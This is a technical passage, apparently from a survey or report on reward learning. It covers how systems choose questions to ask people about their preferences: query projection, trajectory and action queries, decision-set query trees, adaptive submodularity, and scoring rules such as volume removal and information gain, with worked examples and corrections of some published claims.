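In slides about their paper, Zhang and colleagues call greedily built trajectory queries "unboundedly suboptimal", which is true of their EVOI but not of their EPU when values are non-negative. A greedily built query can have zero EVOI even when the best trajectory query has a high EVOI. But even a system that asks nothing gets at least $1/k$ of the EPU of the best $k$-response query. In the toy example, the robot still gets 5.5 out of 10 after asking the worthless question. To avoid wasting its only question, the robot can greedily build a policy query, then look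 for a trajectory query whose answer predicts how she would have answered the policy query.

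## Replacing a policy query with one a person can answer

On the 5 × 30 grid of the rock experiment, a policy lists a move for each of the 150 cells. To choose between two policies, a person has to work out where the robot would probably go under each one, allow for moves that go wrong, and average what she would get. Many entries hardly matter because the robot will rarely or never reach those cells, but she can't tell which ones without doing this calculation.

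The system can still use a policy query to choose an easier question. It starts with the policy query it would ideally ask, then asks the person the permitted question whose answer best predicts her answer to that query. Cohn calls this *query projection*.

### Predicting the answer to the ideal question

Let $q^*$ be the policy query the system would like to ask and $q$ a question it is allowed to ask. Write $P(i\mid j)$ for the probability that she would answer $i$ to $q^*$, given that she has answered $j$ to $q$. Cohn measures the remaining uncertainty by the *conditional entropy*

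$$H(q^*\mid q)=-\sum_j P(j;\psi)\sum_i P(i\mid j)\log P(i\mid j),$$

and the system asks the permitted question that makes it smallest. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The entropy is 0 if her answer to $q$ always settles $q^*$, and 1 bit if a two-option target is still a coin flip.

In one of Cohn's examples, an agent recommends homes in Boston. The two best homes on its list are both affordable and close to the subway, but only one is in a gated community. The buyer feels strongly about gates, and the agent is uncertain whether she is for or against them. The ideal question would ask her to choose between these two homes, but the agent can only ask about four others. Two of those are far too expensive and differ only in whether they have a gate. The other two are affordable and differ only in their distance from the subway. The agent should ask about the expensive homes,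 although it would never recommend either, because her choice between them perfectly predicts her answer to the ideal question. If it considered only which of the four homes would suit her best, it would ask about the affordable pair and learn nothing about gates.

Projection works less well when no permitted question comes close to the target. In the running example with policies A, B and C, the ideal two-option question is "B or C?", with an EPU of 10. Suppose the person can't compare policies but can answer either of these:

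| Question | Answer and its probability | Chance that she would say "B" | Entropy left, in bits | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it $r_1$?" | Yes, 1/4 | 1 | 0 | |
| | No, 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.918 | |
| | *Average* | | 0.689 | 7.75 |
| "Is A worth more than 5?" | Yes, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| | No, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| | *Average* | | 1 | 8 |

Projection picks "Is it $r_1$?", which is worth a quarter of a point less than the threshold question. The threshold question doesn't reveal whether she prefers B or C, but it shows when the system should keep A, and the target does not include A.

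A simpler rule has no target and picks the question that minimises the expected uncertainty about which of all the policies is best. Here it does better than projection. Before any question, the best policy is A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. On average, the threshold question leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and "Is it $r_1$?" leaves 1.19, so the rule picks the threshold question. The rule's weakness is that it counts all uncertainty equally, even between policies that are almost equally good.

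Cohn gives an example meant to show that projection avoids this weakness, but his numbers don't support this. A safe policy is always worth 0. Three gambles pay 1, 2 and 3, each in a different one of three equally likely cases, and lose 300 in the other two. The ideal question is "third gamble or safe?", but the system may ask only "first gamble or safe?", which has an EVOI of 1/3, or "second or third gamble?", which has an EVOI of 0. Cohn says projection picks the useful question, but it actually picks the worthless one, because that leaves only 0.46 bits of uncertainty about the answer to the ideal question, compared with 0.67 for the useful one. The answer to the worthless question changes how likely the third gamble is to be the right choice, but never makes it likely enough to justify risking a loss of 300.

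### How much the substitute can lose

Cohn proves a limit on how much the substitution can cost. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the possible answers, so it is at least $-\log$ of the largest probability. With natural logarithms, the most likely answer to the target therefore has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$. After she has answered $q$, the system can adopt the policy that this most likely answer names. It is wrong with probability at most $1-e^{-H}$, and a mistake costs at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. The function $1-e^{-H}$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the bound also holds for the average entropy:

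$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q^*,\psi)-\mathrm{EVOI}(q,\psi)\;\le\;\big(1-e^{-H(q^*\mid q)}\big)\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}).$$

No question with $k$ answers beats the best policy query, so the same bound limits the loss compared with the best permitted question.

The bound is useful only if the match is nearly perfect. In the running example, 0.689 bits is 0.477 nats and values range from 0 to 11, so the bound is about 4.2. The ideal question has an EVOI of 4, so even a worthless substitute would satisfy the bound, although the actual loss is 2.25.

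If the system builds its target greedily, Cohn's bound allows a further loss of up to $1/e$, or 37%, of the range of values. His proof applies the greedy guarantee to EVOI, for which it does not hold, but the conclusion is correct. The guarantee does hold for EPU once all values are shifted so that the lowest is 0. For $k$ options, it limits the extra loss to $(1-1/k)^k$ of the range, which is 25% for two options and never more than 37%.

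Projection's main advantage is speed. To calculate the EVOI of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a system must solve 2,000 planning problems, one for each possible answer. With projection, it plans only while it builds the target. Scoring the permitted questions then takes belief updates but no planning, so a longer list adds little computation.

Cohn tested the method on housing data describing 506 Boston suburbs by 14 statistics each, treating each suburb as a home. The agent could recommend any of 15 homes but could ask a simulated buyer only about pairs from a separate random set. Only an exhaustive search of the permitted questions found better questions than projection did.

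He then designed a case to make projection fail. He added two risky homes whose values depended entirely on two features, and shrank those features in the homes the agent could ask about. The ideal question was always about the risky homes, but the permitted questions revealed little about the features that mattered for them. When he scaled the features to less than about 0.3 of their normal size, projection did worse than the rule with no target, and at zero it did no better than random choice. Even at larger sizes, projection missed questions that exhaustive search found, where one answer was unlikely but informative enough to justify buying a risky home. Projection instead selected questions that reduced the entropy moderately whatever the answer, often without changing the decision.

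### From policies to short runs

Zhang and colleagues project policy queries onto trajectory queries. There are too many possible sets of runs to score each one, so the robot scores starting states instead. All the runs in a query share a starting state, which can be any state, such as one just before a junction where the policies in the robot's target query diverge.

The robot first builds its target greedily. For each policy in the target, it lists the reward candidates under which that policy beats the others, picks one of them, and computes the best policy for that candidate alone. From each possible start $s$, it samples a short run from each of these new policies and calculates how uncertain it would remain about the target query. The score of the start is the average over many samples:

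$$h(s)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim U(s)}\big[H(q^*\mid q)\big],$$

where $U(s)$ is the set of new policies and $q$ is a set of runs, one from each. The paper says that the robot picks the state with the highest score, but this must be a slip, since a high score means that the answer would predict little. Once it has a start, the robot shows the person one run from each policy in $U(s)$. *CRED* (2026) extends the choice to the environment itself and looks for surroundings in which a comparison would be most informative.

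The robot doesn't show runs of the target policies themselves because Zhang and colleagues assume that the person picks the run closest to what she would do herself:

$$\text{her choice}=\arg\min_{u\in q}\ \mathbb{E}_{u^*\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t} d(u_t,u^*_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under her true reward function, $u^*$ is a run of it, and $d$ is the distance between two states. On the grid, this distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. A policy in the target is often a compromise between several reward candidates. In the rock experiment, one such policy avoids rocks, although every candidate rewards collecting some rocks. A run of that policy may not resemble anything she would do herself, whichever candidate is right.

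This replacement can lose information. Suppose the target query is whether she wants the 5-point rocks or one of nine other groups. The robot shows a run that collects the 5-point rocks and a run that collects, say, group 3. If she wants group 7, her answer depends on which run happens to pass closer to group 7. The robot accounts for her answering rule when it updates its belief, but it learns less than it would have from the policy query.

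### Choosing runs without a target

The rule that people pick the run closest to their own behaviour comes from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They wanted questions for an expert who can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it. Earlier work had required runs long enough to represent a whole policy, but they thought short clips would be easier to judge. In their model, the expert can make mistakes, mostly when the two clips are about equally far from what she would do.

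Two methods have been proposed for choosing the clips. *Query by Disagreement* draws two policies at random from the system's current belief about which policy the expert has in mind, and runs both from the same state. If the runs differ enough on average, the system shows them to the expert. Otherwise it tries another state. Clips that differ a lot are also easier for the expert to tell apart. *Expected Belief Change* generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer is expected to change the belief most, measured by the total change in probability over all the possible policies. Neither method considers how the system would use the answer.

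Wilson and colleagues tested both on four standard control tasks with a simulated expert who followed a hand-designed policy. Clips were 10 steps long, except in a bicycle-riding task, where they were 300 steps long but lasted only a few seconds. They report that choosing queries actively can be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, show one new run at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. Their main application is swarm robotics, where an expert can judge what a group of robots does but can't write a reward for each robot or demonstrate the right behaviour. The system summarises a run $u$ by the share of time it spends in each kind of sensor and motor state, and assumes that the expert's utility is a weighted sum of these shares. It prefers new runs with a high expected utility of selection,

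$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(w\cdot u,\;w\cdot u_{\text{best}})\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over all the weights that fit the expert's earlier answers. A policy's score is the average over the runs it produces.

This average is too hard to compute, so APRIL replaces all the weights that fit each possible answer with a single representative set. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation loses the EUS guarantee. The exact version also lacks the guarantee in random environments, where a lucky run can become the best so far, after which comparisons with it provide little information.

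Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from an expert's demonstration, on two tasks. In the first, a simulated cancer treatment, the system chose drug doses over 12 months. A fixed rule stood in for the expert and preferred the run with the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity. In the second, an underpowered car had to climb a hill. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after two rounds in the cancer task and about seven in the car task. APRIL, which had no demonstration, caught up after 15 comparisons in both.

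### What projection gained in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared projection with Expected Belief Change, Query by Disagreement and random trajectory queries, but not with APRIL. They used the rock grid again, with four-step runs. They tested $n$ reward candidates and $k$ options at $(n, k) = (5, 2)$, $(10, 2)$, $(5, 4)$ and $(10, 8)$, and averaged each data point over 40 trials with new rock positions. They couldn't compute the best trajectory query even on this small grid, so they used policy queries as the upper benchmark.

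With two options, projection had a higher EVOI than any other method. Its lead was larger when some rocks were worth more than others, because the target then singled out the candidates with valuable rocks, while the other methods were aimed at reducing uncertainty about all of them. The lead shrank as the number of options grew relative to the number of candidates, because a question with four options can separate most of five candidates however the robot chooses the runs.

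At the same time, trajectory queries fell further behind policy queries. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is hard to find eight short trajectories from one starting state that reveal as much as eight policies. So with many options, choosing trajectories carefully helps less and their limits matter more.

The second test was a simplified driving task with five kinds of driver. A nice driver avoids other cars, a nasty one tries to hit them, and a dangerous one changes lanes just before a collision. The other two are nice but prefer the left-most or the right-most lane. In one situation, the robot can show a run that passes a car on the left, one that passes it on the right, and one that drives straight into it. A good two-option question includes the collision, since it matters most whether the driver wants to hit cars. Query by Disagreement picks the left and right runs because they are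 furthest apart, although both avoid the car. Expected Belief Change does not strongly favor any pair, since all of them would change the belief. With two options, projection did as well as the greedy policy query. Expected Belief Change did worse but caught up when the question had more options.

Projection took a few seconds longer than the other methods, which matters little if the robot can ask only once. But the test suited projection, because Wilson and colleagues designed their methods for a series of questions. The simulated operator also chose runs by exactly the rule that the robot assumed. The results therefore show that a target helps the robot choose a question, but not that people answer such questions as the robot expects.

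### Asking about one action

People may also find it easier to answer an action query, which is about the choice of action in a single state. In Safe and Risky, where there is only one decision, this is the same as the policy query. In longer tasks, it covers only one entry of the policy, but her answer also depends on what she expects to happen later. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), assume that she chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the long-run value of the action and $\alpha$ is her precision. Her answer therefore provides information about distant rewards if she can plan ahead.

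They compared two ways of choosing the state. The first picks the question with the highest expected gain in value, and the second, *Active Sampling*, picks the state where the best action is most uncertain. The first test used a grid of 441 cells, with two regions that could each be a goal or a puddle, and 2,500 reward candidates. For the first question, choosing by value worked best at every discount factor tested. At a discount factor of 0.2, where only the near future counts, Active Sampling was about as good as random choice because it also selected states too far away to matter. At 0.999, choosing by value led to questions about the area around the goal, where the robot would spend most of its time.

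In a driving task with infinitely many possible states, the robot could only score a random sample of questions. Scoring a question by value took about 200 times as long as scoring it by uncertainty, so Active Sampling, which uses uncertainty, found better questions when the robot had less than three seconds to choose. With more time, choosing by value found better ones. A hybrid that used Active Sampling to rank 16 questions, then checked them by value until time ran out, matched or beat both. The two-page version of *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011) reports that when computing time didn't matter, the best of 16 questions by value was more useful than the best of 1,024 by uncertainty.

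Cohn and colleagues suggest showing the state as a short simulated video or an annotated picture. They simulated the operator, so they did not test whether people would understand either format. Query projection works with any set of permitted questions, so a robot could also use it to choose which state to ask about.

### Showing more of a policy

One can also keep the policy query but present it in a form that people can judge. In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), an expert answers each question by comparing two sets of trajectories instead of two single trajectories. The paper leaves the hard case, sets produced by random policies, for future work.

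The example of Safe and Risky shows why. Suppose a person sees two runs of each policy and compares the total rewards. If one run of Risky ends well and the other badly, her answer shows which policy is better, as in the two-round version of the task. If both end well or both end badly, her answer is the same whatever the middling outcome is worth. With randomly drawn runs, the question is therefore informative only half the time, and its EVOI is 0.5. The system can raise the EVOI to 1 by deliberately showing one good and one bad run of Risky, which matches the policy's true odds. But if it shows two good runs and she takes them as typical, she will choose Risky even when Safe is better for her.

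Whether any substitute is worth using depends on how often people misjudge the policies themselves. The experiments with projection, clips and action queries all used simulated people, so they can't show how often this happens.

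## Asking several questions in sequence

A person who answers one question will often answer a few more, and a system can use each answer to choose the next question. A system with only one question can limit itself to asking the person to choose between policies without losing anything. Cohn and colleagues (2014) use a problem with four decisions to prove that this is no longer true with two questions.

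### Four decisions and two questions

Suppose four decisions are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the person, and the system considers all 24 ways of assigning these values to the decisions equally likely. The values are invented for this example, and Cohn and colleagues require only that every order is possible. A system that acts without asking gets 1.5 on average.

If the system can only ask her to compare two decisions, each answer rules out only one. After two questions, at least two decisions could still be the best. The system's best strategy is to ask whether she prefers decision 1 or decision 2, then ask her to compare the winner with decision 3. This finds the best of those three, but a quarter of the time the decision worth 3 is decision 4.

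The learner could instead use a decision-set query and ask the human whether the best decision is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. It would then ask her to compare the two decisions in the group she names, so it would always find the best one.

| Questions | Value if the system acts after one | Value after both |
|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2?", then the winner against 3 | 2.33 | 2.75 |
| "{1, 2} or {3, 4}?", then a comparison within the group | 2 | 3 |

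The advantage of asking about groups of decisions rather than single decisions grows quickly with the number of questions. A question about $k$ single decisions rules out at most $k-1$ of them, so $n$ such questions are guaranteed to find the best of at most $n(k-1)+1$ decisions. If each question instead compares $k$ groups, $n$ questions can find the best of up to $k^n$ decisions. With ten two-option questions, the limit is 11 decisions when asking about single decisions and 1,024 when asking about groups.

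### Why questions about groups are enough

A *query tree* is a plan for asking $n$ questions in sequence. It specifies the first question and, after each possible answer, which question to ask next. Its EVOI is the expected gain from acting on all $n$ answers. Cohn and colleagues prove that for any finite set of decisions and any belief, the best tree of decision-set queries has an EVOI at least as high as that of any other tree with the same $n$ and $k$, whether its questions are about rewards, thresholds, trajectories or anything else.

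A tree that asks $n$ questions in sequence, with $k$ answers each, can produce $k^n$ different sequences of answers. The proof replaces the tree with a single question that has $k^n$ possible answers, each as probable under every reward function as the matching sequence. This question leads to the same beliefs as the tree, so it has the same EVOI. By the one-question theorem, some decision query with $k^n$ options is at least as good. The proof then turns that query back into a tree.

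The system can then unfold that decision query into questions about groups. It divides the $k^n$ options into $k$ equal groups and asks which group contains the best option. It divides the group she names in the same way and asks again. After $n$ questions one option remains, and it is the option she would have picked from the full list. Hence

$$\max_{\text{all trees}}\mathrm{EVOI}\;\le\;\max_{k^n\text{-response queries}}\mathrm{EVOI}\;=\;\max_{k^n\text{-option decision queries}}\mathrm{EVOI}\;\le\;\max_{\text{decision-set trees}}\mathrm{EVOI}.$$

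Decision-set trees are among the trees on the left, so all four quantities are equal. The construction also shows that no group needs more than $k^{n-1}$ decisions. Like the one-question theorem, the result assumes she answers the new questions without error.

### Computing the tree

The proof also gives an algorithm, which finds the best decision query with $k^n$ options and then splits those options into groups. With $m$ available decisions, an exhaustive search takes time proportional to $m^{k^n}k^n$, and greedy construction takes time proportional to $k^{2n}m$. For yes-or-no questions, each additional question makes the greedy search take four times as long. Ten questions require a list of 1,024 decisions, and twenty require more than a million.

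Building the question tree greedily gives the same guarantee as before, with $k^n$ options in place of $k$. For two yes-or-no questions, the greedy tree has at least 68% of the best EPU if no value is negative, and at least 58% of the best EVOI. Both bounds approach 63% as the number of questions grows.

If $k^n$ is at least as large as the number of decisions, the system can put every decision on the list without searching. Nine yes-or-no questions about groups are enough to find the best of 506 homes, because $2^9=512$. Comparing homes two at a time would take 505 questions.

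### Groups that a person can understand

The main objection to decision-set queries, which Cohn and colleagues raise themselves, is that people would find them hard to answer unless the groups match categories they already understand. A driver can probably say whether she prefers motorways or back roads. But a home buyer shown 506 homes split arbitrarily into two halves has to find the best home in each half before she can answer. The proof works with any division into equal groups, so the system can look for familiar categories, but the options may not fall into any.

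The method can tolerate some mistakes. In the four-decision example, suppose she compares single decisions perfectly but names the wrong group with probability $e$. When she names the wrong group, the system ends up with the better of two decisions drawn from those worth 2, 1 and 0, which averages $5/3$. The two questions are therefore worth $3-\tfrac43 e$, which is more than the 2.75 from two ordinary comparisons if $e$ is below about 19%.

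### Choosing each question as if it were the last

Planning a whole tree takes a lot of computation, so systems commonly ask the question with the highest EVOI, update their belief and repeat. The four-decision example shows how this can go wrong. If the system has to act after one answer, a comparison is worth 2.33, and by the one-question theorem no other two-answer question is worth more. The question about groups is worth only 2, because the answer leaves two decisions tied. A myopic system therefore starts with a comparison, after which no second question can bring its average above 2.75.

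Some questions are valuable only in combination. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which six outcomes form a ring and a person likes two neighbouring ones. The system assigns equal probability to each of the six neighbouring pairs. On average, an outcome she likes is worth 0.95 and any other is worth 0.05. The system can choose one of six gambles, each of which gives one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe option worth 0.75.

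Without information, each gamble averages 0.35, so the system takes the safe option. Suppose it asks about one outcome and she likes it. Two pairs are then still possible, and the best gamble averages 0.725, just below the safe option. If she doesn't like it, four pairs remain and the best gamble averages 0.5. Neither answer changes the decision, so the question has an EVOI of 0, and a myopic system limited to such questions never asks any. But two such questions together are worth 0.10, and three together always identify the pair and are worth 0.20.

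A policy query does better here. Asking her to choose between one of the gambles and the safe option has an EVOI of 0.033, because there is a one-in-six chance that the gamble matches her pair. But policy queries don't solve the problem in general, since the myopic system in the four-decision example could ask any question. *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and colleagues, 2015) notes that choosing questions myopically by value of information can perform arbitrarily badly.

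Boutilier's solution is to model the whole conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, an MDP in which the system can't see the current state. The hidden state is the person's reward function, which never changes. Each question $q$ has a cost $c(q)$ and changes the belief, and adopting a policy ends the conversation. With discount factor $\delta$, the value of a belief is

$$V(\psi)=\max\Big\{\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\psi},\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\delta\sum_j P(j;\psi)\,V(\psi\mid j)\Big]\Big\}.$$

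The system should stop asking when the first term is larger. A myopic system replaces $V(\psi\mid j)$ with the value of acting immediately after answer $j$, so it ignores the value of later questions.

The equation is hard to solve because $V$ must cover every possible belief. Boutilier approximated it with quadratic functions fitted in advance, so choosing a question during the conversation took only hundredths of a second. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the fitting took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The approximation was inaccurate enough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

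### When choosing one question at a time is nearly optimal

Within a single policy query, submodularity limits how much greedy construction can lose. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend the idea to sequences. Let $f$ measure what a set of answers has achieved, and let $\Delta(q\mid a)$ be the expected increase in $f$ from asking $q$ after the answers $a$. The measure is *adaptive submodular* if

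$$\Delta(q\mid a)\;\ge\;\Delta(q\mid a')$$

whenever $a'$ contains all the answers in $a$ and possibly more. In other words, earlier answers can make a question less useful but never more useful.

If $\Delta$ is also never negative, a system that always asks the question with the largest $\Delta$ gets at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the expected $f$ that the best plan achieves with the same number of questions. With twice as many questions as the best plan, it gets at least 86%. If errors in the belief lead the system to ask questions with only half the largest $\Delta$, it still gets at least 39% with the same number of questions as the best plan.

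EVOI generally lacks adaptive submodularity. In the ring example, asking about an outcome gains nothing at the start but 0.20 after she says she likes the outcome next to it. In the four-decision example, asking "1 or 2?" gains 0.83 at the start and 1 after she says the best decision is in {1, 2}. Golovin and Krause prove that without adaptive submodularity, even finding a roughly optimal plan can be computationally intractable.

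If her answers are noiseless, the total probability of the candidates they have ruled out is adaptive submodular. This supports *belief-halving*, or choosing questions that split the remaining probability as evenly as possible. But a system that needs a good policy may waste questions distinguishing reward candidates that call for the same policy.

### Stopping when the decision is settled

Chen and colleagues constructed an adaptive submodular measure that also takes the decision into account. For each decision, they define a *decision region*, which here is the set of reward candidates under which that decision is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. The system stops asking once all the remaining candidates lie in one region, and the goal is to reach that point at the lowest expected cost.

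The tolerance can change which question to ask first. In the running example, A is the best policy under $r_1$ and $r_3$, B under $r_2$ and C under $r_4$. With no tolerance, "Is A worth more than 5?" is a better first question than "B or C?", although its EVOI is half as high. The system adopts A if she says yes and asks "B or C?" if she says no. This always finds the best policy and takes 1.5 questions on average, whereas starting with "B or C?" always takes two. With a tolerance of 1 point, B is also acceptable under $r_1$, and C under $r_3$, so the answer to "B or C?" is enough to choose an acceptable policy.

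For regions that don't overlap, Golovin, Krause and Ray had proposed a method in 2010 that links every two candidates that call for different decisions. The weight of a link is the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a link when it rules out the candidate at either end, and the system asks the question that cuts the most weight on average for its cost. Regions usually do overlap when there is a tolerance, so Chen and colleagues' method, DIRECT, builds a separate graph of links for each decision. If $f_i$ is the share of weight already cut in graph $i$, the overall measure is

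$$f=1-\prod_i(1-f_i).$$

It reaches 1 as soon as one graph has no links left, at which point a single decision is good enough for every remaining candidate. Chen and colleagues prove that $f$ is adaptive submodular and conclude that the expected cost of DIRECT's questions is at most

$$2g\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+1$$

times the lowest possible, where $g$ is the number of graphs and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any candidate. Decisions whose regions don't overlap can share a graph, which keeps $g$ small.

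This bound relied on an incorrect theorem by Golovin and Krause about the cost of reaching a target value of $f$. *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (Nan and Saligrama, 2017) showed that one step of the proof could count the same case twice. Golovin and Krause then replaced their logarithmic bound with its square. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gave a bound that also depends on the number of available questions.

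Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a bound four times the original, provided that $f$ depends only on the answers so far, never decreases and always reaches the target once the system has asked every question. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, found a problem in which greedy choice costs at least 1.3 times the minimum. This contradicts both the original and the squared bound, which implied that greedy choice would be optimal for that problem.

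DIRECT's measure meets Al-Thani and colleagues' conditions, so its guarantee holds with the extra factor of four. The bound is very loose for small problems. In the running example with a tolerance of 1, two graphs are enough and $p_{\min}$ is 1/4, so the bound allows a cost of up to 26 times the minimum, but DIRECT needs only one question, "B or C?"

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on four practical problems. In film recommendation, where users answered each question by choosing the film they preferred from a pair, DIRECT needed fewer questions than every competitor except an older method for overlapping regions. The older method slowed as the overlap grew, until it could not choose a single question within an hour. In choosing a conservation strategy for whooping cranes, DIRECT and the older method both clearly outperformed myopic value of information. In a simulated task where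 a robot located a button by touch, myopic value of information did about as well as DIRECT, probably because a few tests were enough.

The stopping rule requires answers that rule candidates out. Chen and colleagues allow for a limited number of mistakes by treating each possible pattern of wrong answers as a separate hypothesis. In the crane problem, allowing one mistake increased the number of hypotheses from 8 to 37. Under logistic noise, no answer completely rules out a candidate, so a system that required certainty would keep asking until it ran out of questions.

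### When belief-halving catches up

The disadvantage of belief-halving shrinks when the system can ask more questions. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely reward candidates and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those that remain. After about $\log_2 N$ noiseless answers, only the true reward function is left. The system can then adopt the best policy for it, and no other series of questions could lead to a better choice.

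The running example has four candidates, so $\log_2 N$ is 2. "Is A worth more than 5?" and "B or C?" both split the candidates evenly, so a system using a belief-halving rule might ask either first. If the system can ask only one question, it scores 2 points lower with the threshold question than with "B or C?" If it can ask two, it scores 10.5 with either opening question, as long as the second question splits the remaining pair. Expected Belief Change caught up in a similar way in the driving test by Zhang and colleagues when a single question had more options.

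Belief-halving can do better than myopic EVOI. In the ring example, it keeps asking when no single answer would change the decision, and it finds the right pair in at most three questions. But it needs questions that split the candidates, and noiseless trajectory comparisons cannot split them in the Safe and Risky example. With 2,500 candidates, it also needs at least 12 yes-or-no questions to identify the right one, and more if the person makes mistakes.

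## Choosing trajectory comparisons for the policy they lead to

A system that asks for trajectory comparisons one at a time has to choose a new pair of clips each time. A robot may have hundreds of thousands of pairs to choose from, far too many to calculate the EVOI of each, so most systems use scores that take less computation. Some scores measure how much an answer would reveal about the reward function, and others, like query projection, measure how much it would help in choosing a policy.

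The two kinds of score can conflict even in the running example with policies A, B and C. The example has no randomness, so a clip of a policy is worth exactly as much as the policy itself. Suppose the system also has an old clip worth 5 to the person under every reward candidate, and that she answers without error.

| Clips compared | What the answer separates | Information | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|
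| A and the old clip | $r_1,r_3$ from $r_2,r_4$ | 1 bit | 8 |
| A and B | $r_2$ from the rest | 0.81 bits | 8.25 |
| B and C | $r_1,r_2$ from $r_3,r_4$ | 1 bit | 10 |

She prefers B to A with probability 1/4, so comparing A with B gives $\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.81$ bits. This is less information than comparing A with the old clip gives, but it leads to a better decision on average. A system that maximises information would still rank the comparison of A with B last and, as before, rate the other two equally.

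### Scores based on the reward function

Christiano and colleagues scored pairs by disagreement. They trained each of their reward predictors on a different random resample of the person's answers. If $p_m$ is the prediction of predictor $m$ about which clip she will prefer, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ predictors, the score is the variance

$$\frac1M\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The score takes little compute, but it targets the reward function and has no guarantee. The predictors may disagree most about behaviour that no good policy would include, which could be one reason the method worsened performance in some tasks.

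Sadigh and colleagues introduced *volume removal* in 2017. It measures how much of the belief the system expects an answer to eliminate:

$$1-\sum_j P(j;\psi)^2.$$

In the table, the comparison of A with B scores 0.375 and the other two score 0.5. Disagreement, with one predictor for each reward candidate, is 0.19 for A with B and 0.25 for the other two. For noiseless answers about two clips, disagreement, volume removal and information depend only on how evenly the answer splits the belief, so they rank pairs in the same order.

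This changes when answers are noisy. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car that needs to know how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking its passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would halve the range, but she couldn't tell them apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal has an extreme version of this problem, because two identical clips get the highest possible score. The sum of squares is smallest when both answers are equally likely, and a person who sees identical clips has to pick at random. Volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair usually gets stuck at some other pair first.

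Bıyık and colleagues proposed *information gain* instead. If $H$ is entropy, the information gain of a question is

$$H\big(P(\cdot\,;\psi)\big)-\sum_i\psi(r_i)\,H\big(P(\cdot\mid r_i)\big).$$

The first term is the system's uncertainty about her answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her reward function. Identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. If she errs 10% of the time, comparing B with C scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, but volume removal still scores this pair the same as two identical clips.

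Information gain learned the reward weights faster than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, which included driving and tossing objects into baskets. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on its questions. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found information gain's questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. This is better evidence than most studies of question selection provide, but it compares information gain only with volume removal, not with a score that targets the decision.

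The 2019 paper also claims that choosing questions one at a time by information gain is nearly as informative as the best possible sequence. Its proof applies to a fixed set of questions, but the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, and an answer can make another question more informative. In the running example, comparing A with B gives 0.81 bits at the start but 1 bit after she has said that she prefers B to C. Information gain is therefore not adaptive submodular. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same group later noted that information gain has no known guarantee. Volume removal has one, but it covers only the volume removed.

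The paper's rule for when to stop has a similar gap. The robot subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops when no question has a positive result, which Bıyık and colleagues claim is optimal. An example worked out for this report shows that it is not. Suppose there are six equally likely candidates, each question costs 0.93 bits, and the only available questions are whether the true candidate is 1 or 2, whether it is 1, and whether it is 3 or 4. None of these gives more than 0.92 bits, so the robot stops immediately. But if it first asked whether the candidate is 1 or 2, one of the other two questions would always split the remaining candidates in half. Together, the two questions asked would give 1.92 bits for a cost of 1.86.

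A comparison of two clips gives at most one bit of information, so Bıyık and colleagues (2020) start with demonstrations and then use comparisons to refine what the robot has learned. They prove that this order yields the most information. But demonstrations can mislead the robot. In earlier research they cite, people seemed to want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

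### Scores based on the decision

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) compared 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task. Some sets were much closer to the user's weights than others, but the resulting paths fell into a few groups with nearly the same cost to the user.

They therefore score a pair of paths by how costly it would be to confuse them. Suppose the robot follows $P$, the best path for weights $w^P$, but the user's true weights are $w^Q$. The regret is the cost of $P$ to the user divided by the cost of the user's own best path:

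$$r(w^P,w^Q)=\frac{c(P,w^Q)}{c^*(w^Q)}.$$

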